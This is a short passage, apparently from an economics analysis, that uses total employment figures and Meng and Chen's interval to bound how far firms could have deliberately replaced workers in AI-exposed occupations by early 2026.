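Total employment figures can still put an upper limit on how successful such plans have been. If firms with half of all jobs in the more exposed occupations had each cut those jobs by 20% by early 2026, while other firms changed nothing, employment in those occupations would have fallen by 10% relative to the rest. That fall is outside Meng and Chen's interval, so deliberate replacement on that scale would have been visible unless other firms hired the people who lost their jobs. The figures would not show smaller plans, plans that failed, or plans that firms have yet to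 carry out.
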